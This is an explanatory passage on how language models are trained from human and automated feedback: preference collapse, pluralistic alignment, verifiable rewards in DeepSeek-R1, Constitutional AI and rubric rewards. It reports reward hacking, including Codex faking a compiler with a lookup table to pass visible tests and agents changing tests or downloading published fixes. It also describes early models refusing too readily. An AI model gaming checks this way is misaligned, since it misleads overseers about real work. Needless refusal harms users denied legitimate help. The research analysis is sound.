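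The early policies were too cautious. Many recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think the policies had learned too much harmlessness and too little helpfulness, since "I can't answer that" earns a high harmlessness score and is easy to learn. The data collection method made this worse because raters always picked the more harmful reply. The conversations therefore grew more harmful, and the comparisons contained few examples of an excellent response to a harmful request, such as explaining the danger and trying to talk the person out of it. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

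The final model was much less harmful than one trained only for helpfulness, and still very helpful. Raters preferred its replies to those of professional writers 56% of the time, although the researchers considered many of the prompts easy. RLHF also improved the larger models' scores on most standard language tests, whereas it had lowered InstructGPT's scores on several. But although the trained models behaved better in conversation, their gender biases closely matched those of the models they started from.

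### How 60% becomes 98%

Most of the raters in this experiment worked in the United States, and when the researchers checked, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the model replied that it had no opinion, then cited American law and the share of Americans in favour. Bai and colleagues suspect that this focus on America came from training in English with American raters. The researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of comparisons, and guessing would give 50%.

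Training can greatly exaggerate such disagreements. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on their first short story, and 60% of raters prefer a blunt reply while 40% prefer a gentle one. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is:

r_blunt − r_gentle = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, the best policy under the KL penalty gives them in the ratio:

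blunt : gentle = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so users get the blunt reply 98% of the time. The preference of 40% of the raters has almost disappeared. The result depends on both the size of the majority and the strength of the penalty:

| Raters who prefer the blunt reply | Given at β = 1 | Given at β = 0.5 | Given at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
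| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

With no penalty, the model would always follow the majority's preference, even if that majority were only 51%. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it *preference collapse* when a minority's preference has practically no effect. They stress that this can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

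The starting model can also distort the result. If it is nine times as likely to give the gentle reply as the blunt one, then at β = 1 the trained policy gives the blunt reply only 14% of the time, even though most raters prefer it. When Xiao and colleagues drew two random replies from a Llama model, the model often gave one of them nearly all of the probability, perhaps because the replies differed in length.

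Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, −log π(y | x). The best policy then gives each reply with probability proportional to e^r, which in this example is exactly 60% and 40%. Since a reward for variety would also encourage gibberish, they apply it only to replies that are reasonably likely under the starting model. In tests on two models, this reduced a measure of the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. On the Llama model, the average reply grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

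But matching the raters' proportions may not be what users need. If 60% of users prefer blunt replies and 40% prefer gentle ones, as the raters do, and the system picks each reply at random in those proportions, only 52% of users get the kind they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving the blunt reply would satisfy 60%, and asking users which kind they want could satisfy nearly everyone. If the 40% disagreed only because they had a fact wrong, reducing their influence would improve the replies. Preference collapse does the most damage when people differ in taste or values and the system cannot find out what a particular user wants.

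### Disagreement between countries and groups

To study such differences, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They talked to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects such as abortion. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

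No model suited most people. In the US sample, even the most popular model was the participant's first choice only 45% of the times it answered, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four answers. Some of this variation must come from the questions people asked and from chance differences in the replies. But preferences still differed when people asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

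Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that served the population well on average, but served non-white participants worse than the models chosen by groups drawn from the whole sample did.

The values people reported in a survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. This suggests that even one person's preferences depend on how researchers ask about them. All the participants were online workers who spoke English, so the study probably understates how much people differ around the world.

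Raters can choose only from the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, comparing them can't show which people would have preferred a religious one.

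In a survey, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between replies written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Their preferences varied widely within every country, with the largest number of people near the middle of the range. Nearly all the English replies from 21 language models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the replies matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

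Asking one model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned on these more varied replies learned whichever values the researchers selected, beating the original model in about 70–90% of comparisons, whereas training on ordinary replies had barely changed them. Another language model made the choices in the fine-tuning experiment, so it tested whether training can teach such values, not whether users would be happier with the result.

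Raters' backgrounds also matter for safety. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a 2026 paper on how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs, cites earlier findings that people from different groups often disagree about what counts as hate speech, and evidence that datasets and models disproportionately reflect the views of white, Western, college-educated raters.

### Serving people who disagree

*Pluralistic alignment* refers to attempts to build AI systems that represent diverse values instead of a majority view. A first step is to keep people's disagreements in the data. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before deciding how a system should respond. Zhang and colleagues have released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that makes this easier, since at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

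Developers could learn a separate reward for each user. This would work well for feedback on a short story, because some writers want blunt criticism and others don't. It would work badly for a man who has lost his rent money and wants help deciding what to tell his mother, because a reward fitted to his preferences would favour a convincing lie, and her preferences would not count.

A new user also has no record to learn from. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a way to estimate the spread of preferences from people's demographic groups. On a set of global opinion questions, its estimates were about 9–16% closer to people's real answers than those of an earlier method, though accuracy still varied between richer and poorer countries. But group membership is a crude guide to an individual's preferences, because people within each country differed a lot in the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

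Another approach borrows from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats comparisons as samples from a population in which each rater may have a different reward. In this view, ordinary RLHF is a voting rule that ranks replies like the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for each option a voter ranks below it.

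Suppose a third reply to the short story mixes praise with criticism. Sixty raters rank the replies blunt, mixed, gentle, and forty rank them mixed, gentle, blunt. If raters compare every pair equally often, each reply wins this share of its comparisons:

| Reply | Against blunt | Against mixed | Against gentle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
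| Gentle | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mixed reply gets the highest reward, even though most raters prefer the blunt one. Without the gentle reply among the candidates, the blunt one would have won. The choice of candidates can therefore change the result even when raters' preferences stay the same.

The mixed reply may still be a good compromise, because nobody ranks it last. A rule that leaves the least satisfied group as well off as possible would choose it for that reason. But such a rule has to compare how strongly different people feel, and preference comparisons don't measure that on a shared scale. Voting rules also differ in how they treat minorities, so choosing one is a moral decision.

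### Whether preferences are the right target

All these remedies try to satisfy people's preferences more fairly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from reasons and values, often while making a decision, so a preference alone doesn't show why someone holds it. Preferences also change over time, and an assistant that tries to satisfy them might succeed by manipulating what people prefer.

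They also question the standard argument for adding up preferences, which comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, follows certain axioms of rational choice, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its goal must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, which are numbers that represent their preferences:

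U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that a rational agent has to follow these axioms. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't specify the weights, and he needed a further argument to make them equal. Even with equal weights, satisfying a majority's preferences could harm a minority.

They propose instead aligning each system with standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. For a general assistant, the standard is that of a good assistant, who respects the user's values, leaves hard choices to the user and takes other people into account. Such an assistant might help the man ask his mother for money, but leave out the story about the car and mention where he could get help with gambling.

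This position still leaves room for RLHF. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against comfort. They also note that raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether it satisfies their own desires. On this view, developers can keep collecting comparisons and treat them as evidence about those standards.

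A defender of preferences could answer that people also disagree about roles. Some would say a good assistant writes the message exactly as asked, so negotiating a standard would raise the same question of how to combine conflicting views. A standard also risks paternalism if a company's idea of good assistance overrides what users want. Requiring the assistant to respect the user's autonomy reduces this risk, but someone still has to decide how far that respect goes when a third person could be hurt.

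Another reply is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. This would help a gambler who doesn't know how unlikely he is to win his money back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that some changes, such as adopting a new way of life, give people different values without making them better informed, so it is unclear which set of preferences the assistant should serve.

Developers can at least collect the reasons behind a choice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Two raters might choose the same message to the mother, one because it is honest and the other because it is well written. A comparison records only the choice, but a sentence of explanation from each rater would show their different reasons. Zhang and colleagues collected such explanations for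 44% of their comparisons.

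## Tasks whose answers a program can check

Raters' values and reasons matter much less when a question has one right answer. A program can then check the answers, so the developer needs neither raters nor a reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

### A maths problem and a coding problem

Suppose one training problem is to find the probability that two dice add up to 9. Four of the 36 possible rolls do, so the answer is 1/9. The model writes several solutions, and a program gives each a score of 1 if its final answer is 1/9 or an equivalent such as 4/36, and 0 otherwise. The optimiser then makes the correct solutions more likely and the others less likely.

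With GRPO, the optimiser from the BLEU experiments, the size of the push for each solution depends on how the others did:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the solution's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. For a group of 16 solutions, the values are:

| Correct solutions | A for a correct solution | A for a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
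| 4 of 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 of 16 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the useful questions are those the model solves only some of the time.

A coding problem works the same way, with tests in place of the stored answer. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. A program runs the function on lists that the model hasn't seen. Given 3, 9, 5, the function should return 5. Given 8, 8, 2, the right answer could be 8 or 2, and whoever writes the tests has to choose. The reward is 1 if the function passes every test, and the function may also have to finish within a time limit.

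People still supply much of what the checking program needs, even though nobody reads the solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek collected thousands of programming-contest problems whose official tests weren't public. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's preprint on its reasoning model, a language model wrote candidate tests. DeepSeek threw out those that gave wrong results on contestants' correct programs and, from the rest, chose ones that exposed faults in incorrect programs. The contestants' work therefore determined which tests were valid, although they had never judged a model's output.

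### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's experiment showed how far a reward of this kind can take a model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters and trained it without first having it imitate any solutions. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its reward had two parts with equal weight:

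R = accuracy + format

The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was right, and the format reward on whether the model put its reasoning between two markers before the answer.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, far above the average human competitor's score. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so these habits probably spread because they led to right answers more often.

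Guo and colleagues conclude that the keys to such reasoning are hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation. The result supports them, but some of the pretrained model's problem-solving ability may have come indirectly from models trained with human feedback. Its training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages.

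DeepSeek chose questions whose answers a program could check, including maths problems with a definite answer, contest programming, bug fixing, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science. The company left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a random guess among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time.

Guo and colleagues chose not to use a reward model for reasoning because they had observed that models learn to exploit learned rewards during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computation and complicated the process. In one example from the preprint, a model trained with a reward model for helpfulness got worse at contest programming while its reward kept rising.

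But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, produced text that was hard to read, and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages. The table shows its scores after each stage on AIME and on two tests of conversation, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges its replies against an older model's.

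| Model | Latest training | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1, stage 1 | Imitation of readable solutions | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1, stage 2 | Verifiable rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1, stage 3 | Imitation of solutions and general replies | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, stage 4 | Verifiable rewards and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

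Stage 2 raised the AIME score by 15 points but barely changed the conversation scores, one of which rose while the other fell. Stage 4 raised the conversation scores by 25.5 and 16.7 points but barely changed the AIME score. It used verifiable rewards for reasoning questions and reward models for the helpfulness and safety of general replies. It also included more reasoning practice, so the reward models may not account for all of that gain. DeepSeek used the reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training risked the model exploiting them.

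An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than human raters, made the comparisons used to train DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward. It judged each pair of replies four times with the order shuffled, and the reward model learned from 66,000 of these comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore good evidence that conversation benefits from a learned reward, but not that people have to make the comparisons.

### Passing the check without doing the task

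A program checks only what it was written to check, and an agent can learn to exploit whatever is missing. The classic example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game on which OpenAI researchers trained an agent in 2016. People play it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon and circled it endlessly, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored more than human players without ever finishing the race. Points were easy to count and usually went to good racers, but they stopped matching what people wanted once training had pushed the score hard enough.

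Coding agents have found similar shortcuts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features, as a real user would. One task was to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and saved the results in a table. Its own 2,900-line "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the saved result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

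Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run discarded it because the table had a higher visible score. The run was searching for a solution to one task, not training the model, but an optimiser that received only the visible score would favour the table for the same reason.

Such deliberate tricks were rare in the experiment. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Adding visible tests that combined features shrank the gap between visible and hidden test scores from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

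Agents also take shortcuts during training. The *MiMo-V2.6* technical report (2026) says that agents learning to repair software sometimes downloaded the published fix from the internet and used it to pass the tests. It describes this happening with bugs in Django, a popular web framework. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes other exploits, such as changing the tests or reading leaked information about the original repair. Securing the environment in advance can't stop all of them, because they depend on how the agent decides to look for information. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

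Predefined rewards can therefore fail in the same way as learned ones. But a developer who discovers a loophole in a predefined reward can often close it, for example by hiding the tests or cutting off internet access. A reward model's errors are harder to find and repair because they aren't in any line of code.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

DeepSeek's last stage added new kinds of prompts and new rewards at the same time, so it can't show which of the two improved conversation. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts each, always with the same optimiser, PPO. The prompts came from three sources:

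- competition maths problems with known answers
- web questions with known answers, mostly about science and engineering
- open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project

The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model. The verifier compared the final answer with the known one, using fixed rules for maths and a small language model for the web questions. The reward model scored the whole reply without being given the known answer.

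| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
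| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 contains 500 maths problems, and HumanEval contains 164 programming tasks. No row in the table combines chat prompts with a verifier, because a request for help with a science project has no known answer to compare the response with.

The choice of prompts and reward hardly affected maths scores. Training with the verifier on maths prompts scored 0.6 points higher than training with the reward model on chat prompts. That is a difference of three problems out of 500, whereas two runs of an identical set-up differed by ten. The maths verifier kept a slight lead only on the much harder AIME problems, with 14.3% against 11.7%.

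Conversational performance depended on both the source of the reward and the training prompts. For the web questions, replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.1 to 47.8. The same change added only 4.4 points for maths prompts, perhaps because solutions to a maths problem vary less apart from the answer. With the reward model, the score was 34.3 for maths prompts, 47.8 for web questions and 61.2 for chat prompts.

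Surprisingly, training with a reward model on chat prompts improved mathematical performance, though only 4.4% of the prompts were about mathematics or statistics. This result makes the claim by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that RLHF is ill-suited to the rigorous demands of reasoning seem too strong. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model has learned something about correctness along with people's other preferences. The base model may also have had most of the mathematical ability already, since 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise its MATH500 score to 76.4. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of the problems, so the improvement didn't come only from putting answers in the right place.

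Maths training also improved conversation more than one might expect. With the verifier alone, the AlpacaEval score rose from 4.3 to 29.9, nearly half of the gain from chat prompts and the reward model. Part of the improvement probably came from the model learning to answer the question and stop. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's replies ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after maths training.

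Yin and colleagues also trained a model on maths with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model. It scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than with either kind of training alone. But it scored only 48.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2 after chat training alone.

The pattern held for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval with the maths verifier and 63.6 with chat prompts and the reward model. The gap was smaller for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 23.3 and 35.1. All the models were small, and each run made only 60 rounds of updates, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Short training may make the reward model look better than it is, because the policy has less time to learn to exploit its mistakes. The results may also understate the verifier's benefit, because Yin and colleagues didn't let their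 models reason at length before answering, which is the skill that DeepSeek's long training developed.

Another weakness of the conversation scores is that a language model, Qwen2-72B, assigned them. The judge and the reward model may favour the same traits in a reply, in which case part of the gain would come from matching the judge's preferences. When Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the replies instead, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for the maths verifier and 21.9 for chat with the reward model. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13.

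Length explains little of the gap. Chat training produced longer replies, but AlpacaEval adjusts for length, and chat training still scored higher, 77.0 to 62.8, on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for length and formatting. The two judges and the reward model could still all give higher scores for something else, such as a confident tone. The experiment shows that a verifier misses something that language models score highly in conversation, but no people rated the replies, so it is unclear how much of it users would value.

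### Reasoning before an open-ended reply

Verifiable rewards made long reasoning popular, but rewards based on preferences can also train a model to reason. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* tested this on 7,500 real requests to chatbots. When asked for an essay outline, for example, the model writes down what the user needs, drafts a plan and revises it before replying. The reward model scores only the final reply, so any reasoning that improves the reply earns a higher reward.

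For each model that reasoned first, the researchers trained a matching one that replied immediately. Both kinds first imitated the same replies, with or without a passage of reasoning, and then trained with the same reward model. Their average scores on three conversation tests were:

| Starting model | Imitation, no reasoning | Imitation, reasoning | Reward model, no reasoning | Reward model, reasoning |
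|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Reasoning helped in every pair. Reinforcement learning increased this benefit for the two Instruct models, which had already been trained as assistants, but reduced it for the other two. The reward model made more difference than reasoning, adding 14 to 25 points even for the models that replied immediately. Language models also judged these tests, so the same doubt about shared preferences applies.

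This helps to explain why models trained only on maths did badly on the same tests. They had learned to reason at length, but their reward had never depended on whether a reply was tactful, well organised or useful to the person asking.

### Which reward fits which task

A task rarely comes labelled as checkable or uncheckable. Most contain some of each, in different proportions:

| Task | What a program can check | What it can't | Reward that fits |
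|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | The final answer | Whether a student could follow the solution | Verifiable |
| Software repair | Whether the tests pass | Whether the code is easy to maintain, or breaks something that no test covers | Verifiable, with hidden tests and some human review |
| Formal proof | Every step | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended | Verifiable, once people have checked the statement |
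| Medical advice | Whether a dose is in the permitted range | Whether this patient should go to hospital tonight | Doctors' judgements, plus checks of known facts |
| Essay feedback | Whether a quoted sentence is in the essay | Whether the criticism is fair and helps the writer | Comparisons by experienced teachers |
| Companionship | How often the user returns | Whether the user's life is better for it | People's judgements, including the user's own later view |

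A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program to check each step, so it avoids the difficulty that led DeepSeek to leave out ordinary proofs. Medical advice can be harder to check than it looks. DeepSeek's multiple-choice questions included a few on health and medicine, which a program can mark perfectly, but a patient doesn't provide a list of possible answers and may not mention the symptom that matters.

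Rewarding a companionship agent for return visits, which are easy to count, can do harm. A lonely user may return every night because the conversations help or because they have replaced seeing friends, and the reward would encourage both.

A correct proof that nobody can follow is a mixed case. If a checker accepts 300 pages of formal steps from a model, that is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to know why it is true learns very little. R1-Zero had a milder version of this problem, reaching right answers through reasoning that switched between languages. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and kept it even though it slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model.

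For the proof, a developer could train a reward model on mathematicians' comparisons and have it give each proof a readability score q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if not. Simply adding the two can go wrong. With a reward of c + 2q, a beautifully written wrong proof with q = 0.9 earns 1.8, while a correct but clumsy one with q = 0.2 earns 1.4. Multiplying avoids this:

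R = c × (1 + q)

The wrong proof now earns 0 however well it reads, the clumsy one earns 1.2, and a correct proof with q = 0.9 earns 1.9. Only proofs that pass the check earn a reward, and human judgement ranks only those. The same formula would suit a leaflet about a medicine, where a wrong dose should earn nothing even if the rest is clear and kind. It doesn't work for companionship, where there is no correctness check to supply c.

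## Written criteria and AI judges in place of human raters

A developer can write a rule against insults, but no simple program can tell whether a chatbot's reply contains one. A person or a language model has to decide, and since 2022 developers have increasingly given that job to language models.

### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind kept people as judges but asked them narrower questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot named Sparrow that was trained to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." A rater read one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether it did. One reward model learned from these records to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. Another learned from raters' preferences between replies.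 During training, a reply's reward was its preference score plus its average score across the rules, with added terms from a program that checked whether the reply was valid and concise.

Raters who tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made rule-breaking more common, so the rules added information that the comparisons lacked. Glaese and colleagues note that many of the raters who compared replies had never worked with the rules and may have picked replies that broke them.

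Raters had to use judgment even when a rule was short. For example, one rule forbade financial advice but allowed answers to general questions about investment. Raters didn't always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule. The researchers also had to collect separate conversations for each rule. To protect raters from distressing material, they collected fewer for the rules on insults and stereotypes, and training didn't make Sparrow follow those rules any better.

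### Principles in place of harmlessness raters

Anthropic went further and stopped using people to judge harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained on human feedback for helpfulness only, which would explain how to hack a neighbour's wifi. They had the model criticise its own answer using a written principle and then rewrite it. In the rewrite, the model described the hacking as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers collected four rounds of rewrites for each prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate them.

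This model then wrote two replies to each provocative prompt, and another language model judged which was better under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The reward model learned from the judge's probabilities instead of plain choices. If the judge gives one reply a 70% probability of being better, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that its score is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

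When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot's replies became more extreme. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so no pair could imply a gap larger than 0.41.

The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF method, using 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by the model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot significantly more harmless than one trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that".

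The test favoured the AI feedback, though. Anthropic had collected its human judgements of harm earlier, when raters often rewarded evasive replies, but it told crowdworkers in the new test to prefer replies that explained their objections. Human comparisons collected under the new instructions might have produced an equally good chatbot. But the mismatch also shows an advantage of written principles, because a developer can change them in an afternoon, whereas changing the instructions for raters means paying for new comparisons. When too much training made the chatbot scold users or assure them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve.

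People in this experiment still chose the principles (ad hoc, as Bai and colleagues admit), compared replies for helpfulness, wrote more than 42,000 of the provocative prompts and tested the result. The judge in the main version was a pretrained model that had no training from raters but had learned from human writing what a polite and friendly person tends to say.

### Published standards

Companies now publish much longer documents for this purpose. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) traces Anthropic's current method back to Constitutional AI. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations where the document might be relevant, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the new version relies more on principles than on rigid rules but keeps some absolute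 limits, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of the text, with contributions from several Claude models.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI rewards its models for following the Spec. Since 2025 it has also tested how well they do so, as Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports. The Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users' requests. A judge can use this ranking to settle conflicts between them.

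A document that covers every conversation has to be general. It can require medical advice to be accurate and careful, but it can't give a judge the right dose of a drug for a particular patient.

### A marking scheme for one question

A rubric is a marking scheme, like the one a teacher writes for an exam question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric for language models as a set of explicit, organised and separate criteria that a judge can check one by one.

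Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such marks into a reward. Each prompt x has its own list of k criteria. For a reply y, a language model decides whether the reply meets criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. With wⱼ as the weight of the criterion, the reward is:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps long and short rubrics on the same scale.

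One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man should get in the first four hours. He weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood, with a base deficit of 40 (a measure of how much alkali his blood lacks). The reference answer applies a standard formula, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. GPT-4o turned this answer into seven criteria and sorted them into categories, and the researchers set each category's weight by hand.

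Suppose a model writes two replies. The short one reads, "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours. Correct the acidosis only partly for now, because doing it too fast could harm him." The long one reviews the blood results, notes that they are a reason for caution, works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq.

| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
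| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first correction is partial (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then adjusts the dose for safety (important) | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says that the base deficit calls for caution (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | No |
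| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 | 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 |

The safer reply wins narrowly. A single mark out of ten might have ranked the replies the same way, but wouldn't have shown where each lost points.

A verifiable reward is a special case of this formula. With a single criterion of weight 1, the reward is 1 × c₁ / 1 = c₁. If c₁ is 1 when the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, this is the reward for a maths problem. But only the arithmetic is the same. A program checks whether 4/36 equals 1/9, while a language model judges whether a reply explains a risk, and putting that judgement into the formula doesn't make it more reliable.

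### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best version gave the judge the whole rubric and had it assign one overall rating, instead of combining the criteria with a formula. Compared with training on the same judge's ratings without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench replies, so the model may have learned to write replies that this judge specifically rates highly. The GPQA-Diamond result depends little on how a judge grades, because the questions are multiple-choice.

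A smaller experiment, on prompts from HealthBench itself, separates the ingredients:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

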